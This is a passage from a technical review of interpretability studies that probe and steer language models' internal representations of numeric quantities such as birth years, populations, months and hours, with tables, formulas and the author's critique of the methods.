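Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, varied the size of the push in much smaller steps. For each of six properties, they fitted probes on 1,000 well-known people or places using partial least squares, the method that Takagi and colleagues later used. The probes predicted the model's own answers rather than the true values, which suits a test of whether the model uses what the probes read. On Llama 2 13B, R-squared was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was 0.43.

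They then pushed hidden states along one fitted direction at a time, in five consecutive layers about 30 percent of the way through the model. The strongest pushes matched the extremes in the probe's training data. The table shows the model's answers for Karl Popper's birth year when pushed along two of the birth-year directions.

| Push, as a share of the maximum | First direction | Fifth direction |
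|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1968 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1882 |
| −0.6 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

The first direction is the most closely related to birth year, but the fifth moves the answer more steadily, with a rank correlation between push and answer of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the first. Neither moves the answer by a predictable number of years, and populations were even less predictable. The model normally gave the German town of Zittau 40,000 inhabitants, but a fifth of the maximum push raised this to 1.3 billion, and half the maximum raised it to 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the answer jumps to numbers that are common in text, such as the populations of China and the world.

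Averaged over 100 people or places outside the training data, the rank correlation was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was the hardest of the six properties to read with a probe but one of the easiest to change, which suggests that a probe's score is a poor guide to how well a push along its direction will work.

The researchers also applied each property's direction to questions about the other properties. In Llama 2 13B, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for a direction's own property and 0.58 for the others. In Llama 2 7B, the averages were closer, at 0.65 and 0.53. The 0.85 average seems inconsistent with the low results for longitude and population, so the paper may have calculated the two sets of figures differently. These effects on other properties could be the first sign of a shared code, but they have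 other possible explanations.

### From recalling a year to comparing two

A direction might affect the birth year a model states without affecting its answer about who was born first. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* with yes-or-no questions that compared two people's years of birth or death, or the latitudes of two places. They shifted the hidden state at the second name along the first direction of a fitted probe and counted how many answers changed.

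In Llama 3 8B, pushes along the directions for birth and death years changed clearly more answers than random pushes did. The result for birth years also held in a Mistral and a Qwen model. For latitude, the probe's R-squared exceeded 0.8, but the push did little better than a random one. The model may encode latitude without using it. However, Llama answered at best 56 percent of the latitude comparisons correctly, against 50 percent for guessing, so it may have had no working method of comparing latitudes that the push could affect.

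The measure counts every changed answer as a success, even a change in the wrong direction. If the question is whether A was born before B, making B's birth year later should turn some "no" answers into "yes" but never the reverse. Counting the two kinds of change separately would show whether the push made B seem younger or merely confused the model. The researchers also didn't explore how the results depend on the size of the push.

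The effect disappeared after roughly the first half of the layers, although the year may still be readable in later ones. Similarly, Cacioli found that intervening on number representations worked better in an early layer than in the layer where their logarithmic shape was clearest. By the later layers, the model may have already moved the information to the token where it produces its answer. An experimenter who intervenes at the layer with the best probe score could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use a quantity.

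### Time horizons and choices

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Probes that separated short-term from long-term answers were most accurate at layer 26 (99.2 percent), but pushes worked best at layers 19 to 22. The best push, at layer 22, multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Slightly stronger pushes made the model's writing worse.

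The study also looked at the time horizon, the future date by which the results of a decision will count. When prompts stated one, the hidden states formed clusters in order from seconds to centuries. But the direction encoding this order varied with position in the prompt. It became stable only at the tokens that separate the user's message from the model's reply, where the hidden states also split into two groups according to whether the model would choose the short-term or the long-term option. A probe for time fitted at one token may therefore fail at another in the same prompt. In a transfer test between domains, that failure could be mistaken for evidence that the domains have separate codes.

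Despite this orderly representation, the time horizon had little influence on the model's choices. In one experiment, the model could recommend $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the first option could pay out before it, but the model picked the second in 47 to 53 percent of cases. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Several much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly in at least 95 percent of cases.

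It is also unclear whether the successful pushes changed the model's representation of time or something associated with it. In open-ended answers, a push towards the short term produced the language of emergencies, and a push towards the long term produced the language of strategy. Rios-Sialer and colleagues have the same problem as Mráz and Shenk, whose long-term direction may have encoded abstraction or urgency.

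### Exchanging parts of hidden states between months and hours

Swapping representations between domains is a more direct test of sharing than shifting a representation within one domain. The researcher removes the part of a hidden state that represents a quantity in one domain and inserts the corresponding part from another. If the model behaves as before, its later layers can use either part.

*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with months and hours. A typical prompt described a conference running from January 13 to March 13, then asked when an equally long period starting on May 13 would end. To answer "July", the model has to work out the gap between the first two months and add it to the third.

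Call the three months *A*, *B* and *C*. The researchers ran all 12³ = 1,728 combinations, with ten variations of the names and other details, and split the hidden state on the last token into parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{h}_A + \mathbf{h}_B + \mathbf{h}_C + \mathbf{h}_{AB} + \mathbf{h}_{BC} + \mathbf{h}_{CA} + \mathbf{h}_{ABC}$$

Here **μ** is the average hidden state over all combinations of months, and **h**_A is what a particular first month adds to it on average. **h**_AB is the average hidden state over the twelve values of *C*, minus **μ**, **h**_A and **h**_B, so it contains only what depends on the combination of *A* and *B*. Neither month determines the gap between them by itself, so any code for the gap has to be in **h**_AB. The answer depends on all three months, so a code for the answer has to be in **h**_ABC.

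In Llama-3.1-8B, the parts for all three pairs of months varied systematically with the gap between the two months. Removing **h**_AB at layers 15 to 17 badly reduced accuracy, but removing **h**_BC or **h**_CA barely affected the model's answers. A probe could thus read the gap between *B* and *C* even though the model doesn't need it. The parts also varied with the gap, though more weakly, when a prompt merely listed three months, which suggests that this variation can come from how often months occur together in text.

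#### The exchange and its asymmetry

For the exchange, Arora and colleagues wrote similar prompts about times from 1 to 12 o'clock and matched each hour to a month by number. They then replaced the gap part of a month prompt with the one from the matching hour prompt:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{h}_{AB}^{\text{months}} + \mathbf{h}_{AB}^{\text{hours}}$$

Removing the month part lowered the model's performance, and the hour part restored it. Performance here means how often the correct month was among the model's top three predictions, which was normally 85 percent of the time. The paper plots the recovery layer by layer and doesn't give a single overall rate.

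Inserting an average hour part for a different gap shifted the model's preferences by the corresponding number of months. The insertion worked at natural strength, whereas Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge their circles tenfold. The result also comes close to the standard that Shih and colleagues set, because the model added the new gap to the third month rather than giving one fixed answer.

The effect of the exchange depended on its direction in the two Llama models where the researchers could test this. Moving the gap from hours to months improved accuracy compared with leaving the model unchanged, while moving it from months to hours lowered accuracy, probably because hour prompts supply a cleaner gap. Llama-3.1-8B's first prediction was right about 80 percent of the time for hours and 62 percent for months, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of prompts. In other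 models and pairs of domains, exchanging the gap usually recovered some of the lost performance, but the amount varied.

From about layer 18, the model relied on **h**_ABC instead, which didn't transfer consistently between the two domains. It transferred much better after the researchers fitted a rotation to align the domains' subspaces. The two domains seem to share a code for the gap in the middle layers, but in later layers they appear to represent answers along separate axes with the same shape.

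The evidence for a matching shape is weaker than the evidence for sharing. The rotation used 11 dimensions to match 12 possible answers. If the answers in each domain were all equally far apart, a rotation could match them in any order, including one that paired 7 o'clock with February. The rotation might therefore map each hour to its corresponding month even if hours and months don't have the same circular arrangement. The test prompts used new names and details but the same twelve hours and months, so they couldn't show whether this happened.

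#### Steps rather than lengths of time

These exchanges are good evidence of a shared mechanism, but it seems to count steps rather than measure time, since a gap of two hours can replace a gap of two months. The gap also depends on direction. It is two from January to March and ten from March to January, while a code for distance would give the same value both ways.

The month and hour prompts also had almost the same wording, so the exchange might depend on their common template. Feucht and colleagues' exchange between sums and calendar questions doesn't have this problem, because the two kinds of prompt looked quite different. They also found that the neurons responsible mattered in prompts with other wordings. But their sums also involve counting steps. Steele and colleagues swapped between contexts such as belief and the past, which involve no amounts. None of these exchanges tests distances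 between places or closeness between people.

### What side effects show

Heinzerling and Inui measured side effects across a wider range of quantities. They tested each property's direction on every other property, including across domains such as people's dates and places' sizes. They suggest that the smaller Llama 2 has a general code from small to large, which it converts into a number of years, people or metres depending on the question. The larger model may combine this code with codes for particular properties.

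Real-world links between properties could explain some side effects, but not their high average. For example, pushes along the birth-year direction changed the year of death with a rank correlation of 0.68, and people born later usually die later. But nine properties give 72 ordered pairs. Even if 20 pairs had side effects of 0.9 because of real-world links and the other 52 had none, the average would be only 0.25, well below the observed 0.58 and 0.53.

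An imprecise edit is harder to rule out, because rank correlation measures the order of the answers and not how far they move. Within each test, the question stays the same and only the size of the edit changes. Suppose an edit that moves a birth year by a century also adds 10 metres to a mountain's height. If the height rises a little with each increase in the edit, the rank correlation is 1, even though the directions for birth year and height hardly overlap. This may be why side effects looked so large in Llama 2, while Takagi and colleagues' probes transferred so poorly between attributes in newer models. A transferred probe has to put different items in order, which takes more than a small overlap.

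It would be better to compare the size of the effect with what the target's own direction achieves:

$$E = \frac{\text{change in the target's answer per unit of push along the source direction}}{\text{change in the target's answer per unit of push along the target's own direction}}$$

*E* should be close to 1 if the two domains share their direction completely, and close to 0 if their directions overlap only slightly. The pushes have to be small enough for the answers to change smoothly, which would be difficult for a property like population. Heinzerling and Inui leave open a related question, whether a push that changes a year by 100 would change an elevation by 100 metres or by an amount that is as large for an elevation as 100 years is for a date.

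The direction of the side effect also helps separate the explanations. Places at higher elevations tend to have fewer inhabitants. A push towards higher elevation should therefore lower the model's answer about population if it works through this correlation, but raise it if it works through a general code from small to large. The table lists this test and others.

| Test | Shared code | Correlated facts | Imprecise edit |
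|---|---|---|---|
| Push elevation up and ask about population | Population rises | Population falls | No reliable direction |
| Push along a birth-year direction and ask about a city's area | Area changes | Little change | Area may change |
| Use a push no larger than natural differences | Effect remains | Effect remains | Effect mostly disappears |
| Use other directions of the same length | Little effect | Little effect | Similar effect |
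| Ask a question that involves no quantity | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same unless the facts are linked | Answer may change |

A direction that only makes larger numerals more likely would still look like a shared code in several of these tests. A yes-or-no follow-up question can help distinguish the two. Suppose a push along a direction for spatial distance changes a model's answer about when an event happened from 20 years ago to 80. With the push still in place, a researcher could ask whether someone aged 50 could remember the event. The answer should change from "yes" to "no" if the push changed the model's representation of when the event happened, but stay the same if it only made larger numerals more likely.
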